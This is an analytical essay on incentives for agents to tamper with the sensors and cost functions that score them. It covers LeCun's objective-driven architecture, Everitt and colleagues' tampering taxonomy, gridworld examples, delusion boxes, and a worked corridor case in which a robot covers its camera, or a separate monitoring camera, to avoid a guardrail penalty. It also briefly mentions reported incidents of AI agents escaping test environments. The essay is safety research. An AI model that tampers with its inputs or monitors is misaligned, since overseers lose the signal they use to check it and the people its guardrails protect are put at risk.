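# Incentives to manipulate the perceptions from which an agent's costs are computed

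## How an agent computes costs from what it perceives

An AI agent is a program that takes in sensor readings, such as camera images, and chooses actions in response. Designers often specify its purpose with a cost, a number that the agent acts to keep low. (Much of the literature instead uses a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed, so the agent acts to keep it high.) The designers want the cost to reflect the state of the world, so that it is low when the floor is clean and high when someone gets hurt. But the agent can compute the cost only from sensor data, so the cost can fall either because the world has improved or because the data has changed while the world stayed the same. AI safety researchers have not yet settled whether an agent would deliberately change the data to lower its cost, or which designs would remove its incentive to do so.

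The problem is easiest to follow in a design whose parts are clearly separate. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent made of six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator. It is a position paper and describes no working system. LeCun claims no priority for its ideas, almost all of which other researchers had already put forward. The paper offers a way of fitting them together.

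### One cycle of perception and action

Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot with a camera (the robot is an illustration, not LeCun's). A cycle starts with an observation x, here the current camera image. The perception module passes x through an encoder, a neural network that turns raw data into a compact internal description, the state s:

s = Enc(x)

The encoder keeps information relevant to the task and drops the rest. In a simplified example, the robot's s holds just two numbers, the amount of dirt on the floor and how far the battery is below full charge. In a real system, s would be a long list of numbers without such clear labels.

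Next comes the world model. Given a state and a possible action a, it estimates the state that would follow:

s′ = Pred(s, a)

The world model can predict many steps ahead because its output can serve as its next input. The actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on, and the world model returns the states s[1], s[2], … s[T] that it predicts they would lead to. These are encoded states rather than images. To train the world model, the system encodes the new observation after an action and adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to that encoding.

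The cost module then scores each predicted state:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a measure of how bad the state is right now. LeCun calls it "discomfort" and compares it to pain and hunger. TC is the critic (the letters stand for "trainable cost"), which estimates the intrinsic cost still to come from that state onwards, so that the agent need not simulate the distant future step by step. Both are weighted sums of simpler terms:

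IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + uₖ·ICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁·TC₁(s) + … + vₗ·TCₗ(s)

The configurator sets the weights u and v to suit the task. A plan's total cost is the sum of C(s[1]) through C(s[T]), and the actor searches for the plan with the lowest total. Every module in the proposal is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total, and can adjust the whole plan in small steps to lower it. When the agent has only a few distinct actions to choose from, it can use an ordinary search through the alternatives instead.

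After finding a plan, the agent carries out only the first action or the first few. It then takes a new observation and plans again from scratch. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

Suppose the robot starts with 6 units of dirt and a battery shortfall of 5. Cleaning removes 3 units of dirt and adds 1 to the shortfall, and charging brings the shortfall to zero. The robot plans three steps ahead, and for simplicity it has no critic. With equal weights on dirt and shortfall, the best of the eight possible plans starts with charging. If the configurator triples the weight on dirt, the best plan starts with cleaning.

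| Plan | Cost of each predicted state, equal weights | Total | Cost of each predicted state, dirt weighted 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, clean, clean | 6, 4, 2 | **12** | 18, 10, 2 | 30 |
| Clean, clean, charge | 9, 7, 0 | 16 | 15, 7, 0 | **22** |

The robot does all this before it moves. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes on LeCun's proposal, identifies this as the difference from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. In LeCun's design the cost function is known, so the agent can predict the cost of an action without taking it.

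### What is hard-wired and what is trained

Engineers write the terms of the intrinsic cost by hand, and LeCun insists that learning must not alter them. For a robot, he suggests terms for excessive force on the body, dangerous heat or chemicals, and low energy reserves, along with social terms that make human company and praise pleasant. Meta AI's preview of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), also mentions violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints".

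Training shapes nearly everything else. The encoder and the world model learn from data, largely by observation. The critic learns from the agent's own record of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. The configurator is the least finished part, and Meta AI's preview listed its construction and training among the problems still to be solved. It sets the weights, so although the formula of a term such as IC₁ is fixed, how much that term counts can vary from plan to plan.

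So the hard-wired intrinsic cost takes its input from a trained encoder. For example, LeCun's list of drives includes empathy, which could be motivated by making the intrinsic cost low "when perceiving joy in nearby humans". That cost would depend on whatever part of s the encoder has learned to use for joy, rather than directly on the humans' joy.

The paper also describes a second, faster way for the agent to act. Because planning is slow, the system can train a policy module to imitate the planner's choices, then use it to go directly from state to action without searching or checking the cost. LeCun compares the two modes to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Any guarantee about the planner applies to the fast mode only to the extent that the policy module imitates the planner well.

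### Guardrails and the claim of safety by construction

The 2022 paper is mostly about capability. Safety moved to the front in LeCun's talks of the next two years, under the name "objective-driven AI". In slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023) split what the agent minimises into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, described as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, add that the guardrail costs apply to the entire predicted trajectory. A robot sent to fetch coffee would therefore pay for a collision on the way even if the coffee arrived. In the notation used above, and with the task cost applied to the final state, the planner would minimise

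Task(s[T]) + the sum, over every step t and every guardrail i, of Gᵢ(s[t])

The slides' module diagram still includes the intrinsic cost and the critic, but LeCun does not explain how the old division maps onto the new one. Guardrail costs seem to be intrinsic-cost terms written for safety, since both kinds of cost are hard-wired and take an encoded state as input.

LeCun concludes from this, in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, that a system with hard-wired objectives "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". In its strongest form, the argument is that such an agent can act only by carrying out the plan that scores best on its objectives, which people write and the agent cannot rewrite. People can change its behaviour by changing the task objective, and the search rejects any plan that would break a guardrail before the agent acts. That makes the agent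 steerable in a way that today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not. Developers train those models on examples of good answers, and LeCun complains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that there is always a long tail of prompts that the training did not cover. A guardrail cost applies to every plan the agent considers, however unfamiliar the situation.

Simply adding the planner's cost terms together doesn't justify the word "cannot", because a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the cost of breaking a guardrail. The claim holds only if guardrail costs are too high for any task gain to outweigh, or if the planner rejects every plan that breaks a guardrail. It also depends on good forecasts, and the Harvard slides list "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve.

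LeCun sees the main difficulty as deciding what the guardrails should be, and told TIME that this is less hard than people think because it resembles writing laws. A forum post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, disagrees, arguing that the design could lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost module. There was also nothing to test the claim on at the time. LeCun said of the architecture, in a WIRED interview reposted by AIPressRoom, that "we don't have any demonstration of it at the moment".

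LeCun has since left Meta to build it. The new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence or AMI Labs, is based in Paris and had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, and "are controllable and safe". Research on the weak points also continues. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues that corrects itself during planning when, for example, the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

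LeCun's view of the risks has not softened. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about that year's incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the people who had built the containment: "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." The remark fits the 2022 design, in which an agent is meant to do exactly what its objectives specify. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on the inputs to those objectives.

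### What the agent cannot observe

An agent in the physical world must work from observations rather than the true state of the world, and many different states can produce the same observation. A robot's camera captures the same image whether the floor under a rug is clean or stained. Researchers call this partial observability, and it is normal for anything that relies on sensors.

The sensors turn the true state of the world, w, into an observation x. The encoder turns x into s, and the cost module turns s into a number, the recorded cost C(Enc(x)). The intended cost is the cost the designers would assign if they could see w itself. The agent's search uses forecasts of the recorded cost. No part of the agent computes the intended cost, because no part has access to w.

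The recorded cost can differ from the cost the designers would assign, even when they have chosen the right formula. If the formula assigns one point per unit of dirt, and 2 of the robot's 6 units are under the rug, the recorded cost will be 4 where the designers would say 6. The recorded cost can also be too high. If the encoder classifies a shadow as a stain, the recorded cost of a clean floor rises, and the robot may start scrubbing it.

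Some information also never reaches the sensors, and the encoder discards some of what does, by design. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes the aim as a representation that leaves out whatever the system cannot predict. That is sensible for forecasting, but a detail that is hard to predict can still matter to the people in the room.

LeCun's 2022 paper notes that s may contain "incomplete information about the true world state". In its design, the world model estimates what perception leaves out, with help from the short-term memory, so a robot that watched the rug slide over the stain could in principle keep the stain in its state. But the paper treats the missing information as a source of uncertainty, which makes forecasts less precise and which a planner can handle by considering several possible futures.

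That treatment suits gaps that arise by accident, like the stain under the rug. But the robot has wheels and an arm, so its actions affect what its camera shows next. Some actions clean the floor, while others, such as pulling the rug over a stain or turning the camera to the wall, change the image and leave the floor as dirty as before. The planner compares all of them only by the recorded cost that the world model forecasts, and the guardrail costs depend on the same encoded state. Will the search choose an action that lowers the recorded cost but leaves the intended cost unchanged, or even raises it?

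## Ways an agent can corrupt its own cost signal

A cleaning robot can record a low cost while the floor stays dirty, either by covering its camera lens or by editing the program that computes its cost. These actions interfere with different parts of the system, so locking the program does not stop the robot from covering the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) sorts such cases by the part that the agent interferes with. The paper is about rewards, but its definitions also apply to costs once the sign is reversed.

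They write the observation as O(S; θ). The capital S is the true state of the world (w in the notation above, not the encoder's s). It includes the facts that matter to the task, such as the amount of dirt on the floor. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the relation between those facts and what the sensors show, so a clear lens and a taped-over lens are two values of θ. If φ (phi) stands for the settings of the cost function, then

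recorded cost = C(O(S; θ); φ)

and an agent can lower this number by changing S, θ or φ. The designers want it to change S, and only in certain ways.

| Kind | What the agent changes | What a cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tampering | θ | Tape a photograph of a clean floor over its lens |
| Cost-function tampering | φ | Edit the program so that dirt counts for nothing |
| Feedback tampering, a form of cost-function tampering | φ, through the feedback that trains it | Forge the ratings from which the cost function learns |
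| Gaming | S, in a way the designers did not want | Sweep the dirt onto the sofa, which the formula leaves out |

### The definitions

An agent tampers with its sensors when it changes θ, the relation between facts that matter to the task and the cost function's input, beyond the range of variation that the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues define this relation somewhat loosely, by imagining an intervention that changes one of those facts and checking how the input differs a moment later. Spilling coffee in front of a robot would normally change the input, but not if the robot had taped a photograph over its lens. In LeCun's design the input also passes through an encoder, so the spill would also leave the input unchanged if the agent had corrupted its encoder until dirt no longer registered.

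The definition of cost-function tampering depends on conditions that designers assume will hold, typically that the agent doesn't interfere with the program that computes the cost or with its training feedback. Designers hope that under these conditions the cost function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers with the cost function when it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. Overwriting the program's output also counts as tampering.

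Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a toy environment of square tiles, in which the agent's task is to push diamonds into a goal area. Its cost function wrongly favours rocks at first, but if the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip how rocks and diamonds count. The designers want the agent to stay off these tiles and not walk around the user. An agent that only minimises its recorded cost will violate these conditions by making both rocks and diamonds count in its favour and then collecting both.

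A cost function is a program, so engineers can test it by giving it any input and checking the output. The relation θ is much harder to test because its input is the state of the world.

Gaming does not change θ or φ. The robot with the dirty sofa has an accurate camera and an unaltered program, and the fault is that its cost formula omits sofas. The paper uses the term slightly inconsistently. Its introduction excludes gaming from tampering, while a later passage treats sensor tampering as a kind of gaming in which a false input makes the cost function give the wrong result. The narrower sense, which excludes tampering, is more useful because a better formula can fix the sofa problem but may not help with a covered lens.

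### Reading a causal influence diagram

To work out which of these changes could serve an agent's objective, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a circle for a fact or event that the agent doesn't choose directly, and a diamond for the quantity that the agent optimises. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Two chains of solid arrows matter most for an agent that computes its cost from observations:

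A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → C₂

A₁ → θ₂ → O₂ → C₂

In the upper chain, the robot's action A₁ cleans the floor, so the next image O₂ shows a clean floor and the cost C₂ falls. In the lower chain, A₁ covers the lens with a photograph instead, but O₂ still shows a clean floor and C₂ falls by the same amount.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would lower its cost. In the diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from a decision through the event to a cost. The robot may be able to scratch its own casing, but if no chain of arrows leads from the casing to the cost, scratching it cannot lower the cost.

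Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a precise version of this rule for diagrams with a single decision. Their definition splits a decision's effects in two. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but one variable X responds as though the agent had made some other decision d, while everything else responds to the real one. If the expected cost would then differ, and would do so for every optimal policy, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. In symbols, with costs in place of the paper's utilities,

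E[C with X set to X_d] ≠ E[C]

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent knows when it decides. The theorem states that a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if it contains a path from the decision through X to the cost. "Admits" means that at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. Many models share one diagram, because the arrows show what can affect what and leave out how strongly.

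A path through θ is necessary for the robot to have an incentive to manipulate its perceptions, but it is not sufficient. If the floor is already spotless and the recorded cost is as low as it can go, the robot gains nothing by covering its lens, even though the diagram still contains the path. The inequality also does not distinguish harmful changes to θ from helpful ones. A robot that wipes a smudge off its lens also uses the path through θ, in a way its designers would welcome.

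If no causal path runs from an agent's decision through a variable to its score, the agent has no incentive to influence that variable, but it may still do so as a side effect. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to stir up strong emotions if these make clicks easier to predict. The paper proposes scoring the system on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions, so the system has no incentive to change them, though its posts may still do so. The result also depends on the causal diagram being correct. Whoever draws it has to know, or assume, that there is no direct effect wherever they leave out an arrow.

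The path through θ exists for an agent that computes its cost from observations. Everitt and colleagues conclude (Claim 6) that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its RF-inputs", meaning the inputs to its reward function. A path can show only that such a goal is possible. Everitt and colleagues use "reinforcement learning agent" for any agent that optimises a reward signal, so their claim covers a planner that minimises a sum of recorded costs. Dawid and LeCun use the term more narrowly in their lecture notes, where they distinguish LeCun's planner from reinforcement learning.

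The diagram also shows an incentive not to tamper, because the agent uses O₂ to choose its next action and will act badly if it has blinded itself. In LeCun's design, the agent and its cost function share one observation, which gives the agent some reason to keep that observation informative. If they had separate observations, the agent could falsify the cost function's observation and keep its own intact, so the net incentive to tamper would be stronger.

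### Diamonds taped to the lens

Everitt and colleagues turn the lower chain into a second gridworld with one real diamond, one rock and a goal area. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The agent's recorded cost falls by 1 for each diamond in its latest view of the goal area. The intended task is to put real diamonds in the goal area, which takes one step up and then steps to the right, pushing the diamond along.

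The agent can also corrupt its cost signal by visiting a special tile. Each visit adds a fake diamond to one of the four tiles in the agent's view, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens, so the fakes move with the agent. Another tile adds fake rocks in the same way. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them vanish.

The lowest recorded cost comes from visiting the diamond tile four times and then walking to the goal area. If all four tiles in view then belong to the goal area, the agent records four diamonds where there are none:

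| Plan | Real diamonds in the goal area | Diamonds in view | Recorded cost per step | Intended cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the real diamond | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tape on four fakes | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The detour takes time, so in a very short episode the plan without fakes could still score better. In a long episode, the plan with fakes easily scores better, and once the fakes cover the view, the real diamond adds nothing to the count. In both cases, the cost function correctly counts the diamonds in its input.

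In this gridworld, θ is the set of pictures on the lens, and its intended range is "none". Real sensors seldom have such a clearly defined intended range.

### Hard cases

When a robot turns its head away from a spill, the spill stops affecting its input, so θ has changed. Everitt and colleagues use this as their example of permissible variation, and a robot that could not look around would be of little use. But if the robot faces the wall for the rest of its shift, the classification depends on which camera angles the designers meant to allow. If they meant to allow every angle, the robot has stayed within the intended range and is gaming a cost function that ignores floor the robot can't see. The same behaviour is sensor tampering if they meant to allow only angles that help with cleaning.

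A picture held in front of the camera looks like tampering, even though the camera is working and shows exactly what is in front of it. The relation between the image and the full state of the world hasn't changed, because the full state includes the picture. Everitt and colleagues therefore define θ by the facts that matter to the task, which here are facts about the floor, and the picture breaks the link between those facts and the image.

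Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, call an action "task-focused" if it influences observations only by changing the state. An action that affects observations in any other way is manipulation. This definition doesn't require anyone to specify an intended range. But if "state" means the full physical state, it includes the picture's position, so holding up the picture counts as task-focused. The definition works better for the case they study, in which a language model grades its own answers and so writes the observation directly.

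Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, then stops driving. If the car triggers a bug that makes the receiver report the destination wherever the car is, it has tampered with its sensor. But if the receiver has always reported one particular tunnel as the destination, and the car parks there, it has changed only its own position and not how the receiver works. This second case fits the paper's description of gaming, in which an agent visits states that wrongly earn a good score.

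Africa and Ting recount a real case in which a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the object appeared to be in its grasp. From that position, the image would look much the same whether or not the hand held anything, so the hand had broken the link between grasping and the image. But the designers presumably meant the hand to move around in front of the camera. Unless they had ruled out that position, the hand was gaming a measure that was never good enough to tell a grasp from an overlap in the image. Africa and Ting likewise list the case as reward hacking, the broader term for exploiting flaws in a reward.

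The measuring instrument can also be a person. Suppose an assistant's cost is low when its user reports being content, and the assistant frightens the user into saying so. This is sensor tampering, because the user's report is the cost function's input and no longer reflects the user's real feelings. If the reports serve to train the cost function, the same threat is feedback tampering. If the assistant instead slips the user a sedative and the user really does feel content, the report is accurate and the assistant has exploited a badly specified cost function. LeCun's proposed empathy term is low when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans, so an agent could tamper with its input by forcing people to smile.

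Present-day systems may already be doing something milder. Everitt and colleagues cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to collect more likes. If that is true, and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, Everitt and colleagues would count it as tampering.

Virtual reality fits the definition worst. Everitt and colleagues list it as a real example, since people build headsets partly to make their own reward functions register more interesting surroundings than the real ones. But nobody designed the wearer, so no designer's intentions can set the range. Going by the wearer's own purposes gives mixed answers. A trainee pilot in a simulator is learning to fly, while someone who wears a headset to avoid a real emergency is closer to the robot with the photograph.

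### How much depends on the designer's judgement

Designers decide which facts matter to the task and how far the relation between those facts and the sensors may vary. The imagined intervention can show that this relation has changed, but not whether the change was acceptable. Two engineers could therefore watch the same robot pull a rug over a stain and disagree about whether it had tampered with its sensors, and quite possibly neither would have considered such a case beforehand.

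The same is true of cost-function tampering. In the first gridworld, the tiles that flip the value of rocks count as part of the cost function only because the designers interpret them that way. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from a standard mathematical description of the environment whether tampering has occurred. In a forum exchange, Everitt asked the researcher Stuart Armstrong about an analogy with "stance-dependency", the idea that whether something counts as an agent depends partly on how an observer describes it. Armstrong agreed that the two were analogous "to some extent".

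This makes the definition less useful for detection. Nobody can write a program that flags sensor tampering without first stating the intended range, and a designer who sets the range after an accident can label almost any failure as tampering. The argument about incentives is affected much less. The planner compares forecasts of the recorded cost, which don't depend on the intended range unless someone builds it in. A robot facing the wall gets the same low number whether or not the designers call this tampering. The intended cost also depends on the designers' judgement, and without an intended cost, the recorded cost couldn't be wrong.

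The label affects which remedy people look for. Africa and Ting argue that reward hacking seen today calls for better-specified objectives, while manipulation of the measuring process calls for systems in which agents don't control their reward signals. In borderline cases either approach may work. The designers of the robot facing the wall could count unseen floor as dirty or take away its control of the camera.

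### Where the word "wireheading" came from

Researchers also call much of this "wireheading", a word that goes back to experiments on rats with wires in their brains. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of the psychologist James Olds (2024), Olds was using a hand-held button to give brief electrical pulses to a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the experiments that followed. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats would press a lever repeatedly when the only reward was a pulse to the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain.

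*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives a more mixed picture than the popular story, repeated by Everitt and colleagues, that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the whole day. The stimulation could certainly be a strong incentive, since well-fed rats tolerated more painful foot shocks to reach it than rats deprived of food for 24 hours tolerated to reach a meal.

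The current bypassed the rat's senses and acted directly on its reward system, so Everitt and colleagues group the experiment with cost-function tampering. Sensor tampering would be like making the rat enjoy the smell of food that wasn't there.

Science fiction writers, including Larry Niven, turned the experiments into stories about "wireheads", people addicted to an electric current in the brain. According to the Jargon File's *wirehead* entry, computer hackers probably borrowed the word from science fiction, but they used it for hardware enthusiasts. AI researchers kept the idea of addiction and gradually broadened the rest of the word's meaning. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, still used it in a sense close to the rat experiments. He saw a precise analogy to the rat when an agent raises its observed reward with a delusion box, a device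 that alters its own observations. He argued that the analogy is not as precise for an agent with no reward signal.

Later definitions of wireheading did not clearly separate the reward signal from the sensors. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that modifies "its sensors so they always report maximum reward". In the paper's model, a judge scores the board correctly and the agent corrupts the score before receiving it. Under the 2021 definitions, that is closer to overwriting the cost function's output than to taping over a lens. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, applies the term "wireheading" to an agent that takes control of its "reward signal and/or sensors". *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* uses it for any intervention by an agent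 in how it receives its reward.

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong tried to define the term by starting from a property of the world that people want to optimise and a measuring system that estimates it. He rejected a broader definition, any divergence between true and substitute goals, because it would include nearly every case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimises for it. Usage still varies. Everitt and colleagues mention "wireheading" as a name for tampering with the reward function or its output, as the rats' electrodes did. Africa and Ting reserve it for tampering with the observation channel, which the electrodes bypassed.

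## The argument that changing the observation can be the cheapest plan

The causal diagrams drawn by Everitt and colleagues show only that an agent may gain by tampering with its sensors. To predict that a particular agent will do it, one needs further assumptions:

1. The agent's recorded cost depends on the world only through its observations.
2. The agent can change how its observations relate to the world.
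3. Changing that relation costs the agent less than changing the world in the way its designers want.
4. The agent foresees what it would observe after the change.
5. The agent carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

An agent that satisfies all five premises will tamper with its sensors. It adds up the predicted costs of each plan and chooses the plan with the lowest total, so it doesn't need to want to deceive anyone. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which premise fails, and for which agents.

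### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot meets a person in a narrow corridor. Passing close to the person has a guardrail cost of 20, and a detour costs 4 in time and battery. The robot can also cover its camera, which costs 1, and drive straight on. Driving blind adds an expected cost b, because the robot may hit a wall or miss its turn. All three plans end at the same door, so their task costs are equal.

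The guardrail cost depends on the encoder. If the encoder turns the image from a covered lens into a state with no person in it, and the world model predicts this, the guardrail cost on the predicted states is zero.

| Plan | Recorded guardrail cost | Other costs | Recorded total | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the person | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Take the detour | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
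| Cover the camera and drive on | 0 | 1 + b | 1 + b | 21 + b |

Covering the camera has the lowest recorded cost when b is below 3, because it costs 1 + b and the detour costs 4. The robot therefore covers its camera if b is 2, at a recorded cost of 3, but takes the detour if b is 5. The designers would put the cost of covering the camera at 21 + b, because the robot still passes close to the person and now can't see them. By their measure, this is the worst of the three plans, behind even breaking the guardrail with the camera clear.

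Raising the guardrail penalty from 20 to 2,000 does not change this choice. The recorded totals for the detour and the covered camera are still 4 and 1 + b, because the predicted states contain no person to trigger the penalty. A longer horizon makes covering slightly more attractive. If the cover stays on while the robot passes n people, the plan's total is 1 + nb, compared with 4n for n detours. The value of b below which covering has the lower total rises from 3 for one person to 3.9 for ten.

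### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since a robot gets information about the corridor only from its sensors. But the cost can also depend on earlier observations. LeCun's world model could still represent a stain after a rug hides it, and it could likewise keep the person in the state after the robot covers its lens. The predicted guardrail cost would then still be 20, and covering the lens would cost 21 + b, as the designers want.

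Even an unreliable memory would help. If the planner averages over several possible futures, and the person appears in a share p of them, covering the camera costs 1 + b + 20p. With b at zero, covering it costs more than the detour once p exceeds 0.15. In slides from July 2023, LeCun also mentions planning for the worst case, where a single future with the person in it would rule out covering the camera. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, builds a whole design on having the agent score its model of the environment rather than its observations.

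But training may have the opposite effect, because the world model learns to predict the next encoded observation. If a covered lens encodes as an empty corridor, a world model that still predicts a person is making an error that training will correct. So unless the encoding itself carries memory, premise 4 becomes more likely to hold as the world model's predictions improve.

If nothing has ever blocked the robot's lens, its world model has to extrapolate what would happen, and might predict a high cost or nonsense. But doors swing in front of robots and coats brush against them, and a few such accidents may be enough for the world model to learn that a blocked view goes with a low guardrail cost.

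Premise 2 looks like the easiest to remove, since engineers can seal the camera in a housing that the robot's arm can't reach. That stops the robot from covering the lens, but if the camera faces forwards, the robot can still drive past the person backwards. If engineers try to rule that out while still letting the robot look around, they again face the problem of setting an intended range.

Premise 3 depends on the costs of the actions, which vary from place to place. In a wide corridor the detour might cost only 0.5, and covering the camera would always be the worse plan, because the cover alone costs 1. The same robot could therefore behave perfectly in every wide corridor and cover its camera in the first narrow one, so good behavior under easy conditions is weak evidence of how it will behave under hard ones.

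Designers can also penalise tampering if they can recognise it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, computed the best plan for an agent in a small gridworld, where the agent's needs build up like hunger and a button resets them. In one version, pressing the button improved the best plan's total by only 0.048, and a penalty just above 0.035 per press was enough to remove pressing from the plan. But designers need a list of tampering actions to apply such a penalty, so it works less well for a robot that can block its view in many ways.

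LeCun's planner satisfies premise 5 by design, and LeCun and Manyika still discuss planning as optimisation in their 2026 conversation. But a real search can miss the lowest-cost plan. A planner that improves its plan in small steps might start from the detour and never reach the covered lens, because half-covering the lens adds cost while the person remains visible. This gives some protection, but only while the search is weak, and engineers otherwise have every reason to strengthen it. Agents whose behaviour comes from training rather than from an explicit planner may not minimise predicted cost at all.

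### When the cost has its own camera

In the corridor, once the robot has the means to cover its lens, only b can keep it from doing so. The robot incurs b because it steers by the same camera that feeds the guardrail cost. If an engineer gives the guardrail cost a separate camera, perhaps as an independent check, the robot can cover that one and steer by the other. It no longer drives blind, so b falls to zero. Covering the camera then has a recorded cost of 1, against 4 for the detour, but an intended cost of 21.

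The second camera backfires only if the robot can cover it at low cost. If the camera hangs from the ceiling and covering it would cost 10, the robot takes the detour.

A shared camera is also a limited safeguard, because the robot need not cover the whole lens. A small patch over the part of the image where the person appears would leave the walls and the door in view, and b would again be close to zero. A planner that minimises 1 + b will prefer this selective tampering if its world model can predict the result well enough.

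### The delusion box

The best-known version of the argument is in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They model their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the best expected outcome. No computer could run AIXI, but using it lets them ignore whether an agent is clever enough to find the best plan.

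Ring and Orseau place a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program d, which the box runs. The world returns an observation o′, and the agent receives d(o′). At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything, without penalty. They then ask which of four agents would use the box.

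| Agent | What it tries to do | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Keep down a cost that arrives as part of its observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Make its observations match a goal as soon as possible | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predict its next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement learning agent they work out how strongly it must believe in the box. Let costs run from 0 to 1, let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let c be the average cost of honest work if the box exists. An agent that programs the box to report zero cost expects to pay at most 1 − P, even if everything goes wrong when there turns out to be no box. An agent that works honestly expects to pay at least P × c, even if everything goes perfectly when there is no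 box. Using the box is certainly better once

1 − P < P × c, which is the same as P > 1/(1 + c)

With c at 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time P passes two thirds, and possibly sooner.

The goal-seeking agent can prefer the box at a much lower P, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If three false observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it without the box would take ten steps, the box is better once P exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output a simple, regular sequence, because it keeps mispredicting the real world.

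The reinforcement learning agent is in the position of the robot with two cameras, because it replaces only the cost in its observation and keeps all the other information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them. This doesn't matter in Ring and Orseau's basic setup, where nothing can harm the agent, but it becomes a drawback once they let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The box already supplies the lowest possible cost for as long as the agent's code remains intact, so the agent only has to plan how to keep it intact.

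The knowledge-seeking agent has a different reason to leave the box alone. Whatever it programs the box to output is consistent with every environment that contains a delusion box, so the agent can't use that output to learn which of those environments it is in. It can learn this only by observing the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

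They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. That seems too quick, because a knowledge-seeking robot would probably keep its camera clear but would have no reason to deliver anything or to keep away from people. Hibbard similarly objects that the agent's utility function is very specialised, and looks for a remedy that would suit many kinds of agent. Practical substitutes for knowledge are not safe either. Metoyer recounts an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a "noisy TV" and an action to change the channel, and the television drastically slowed the agent's learning.

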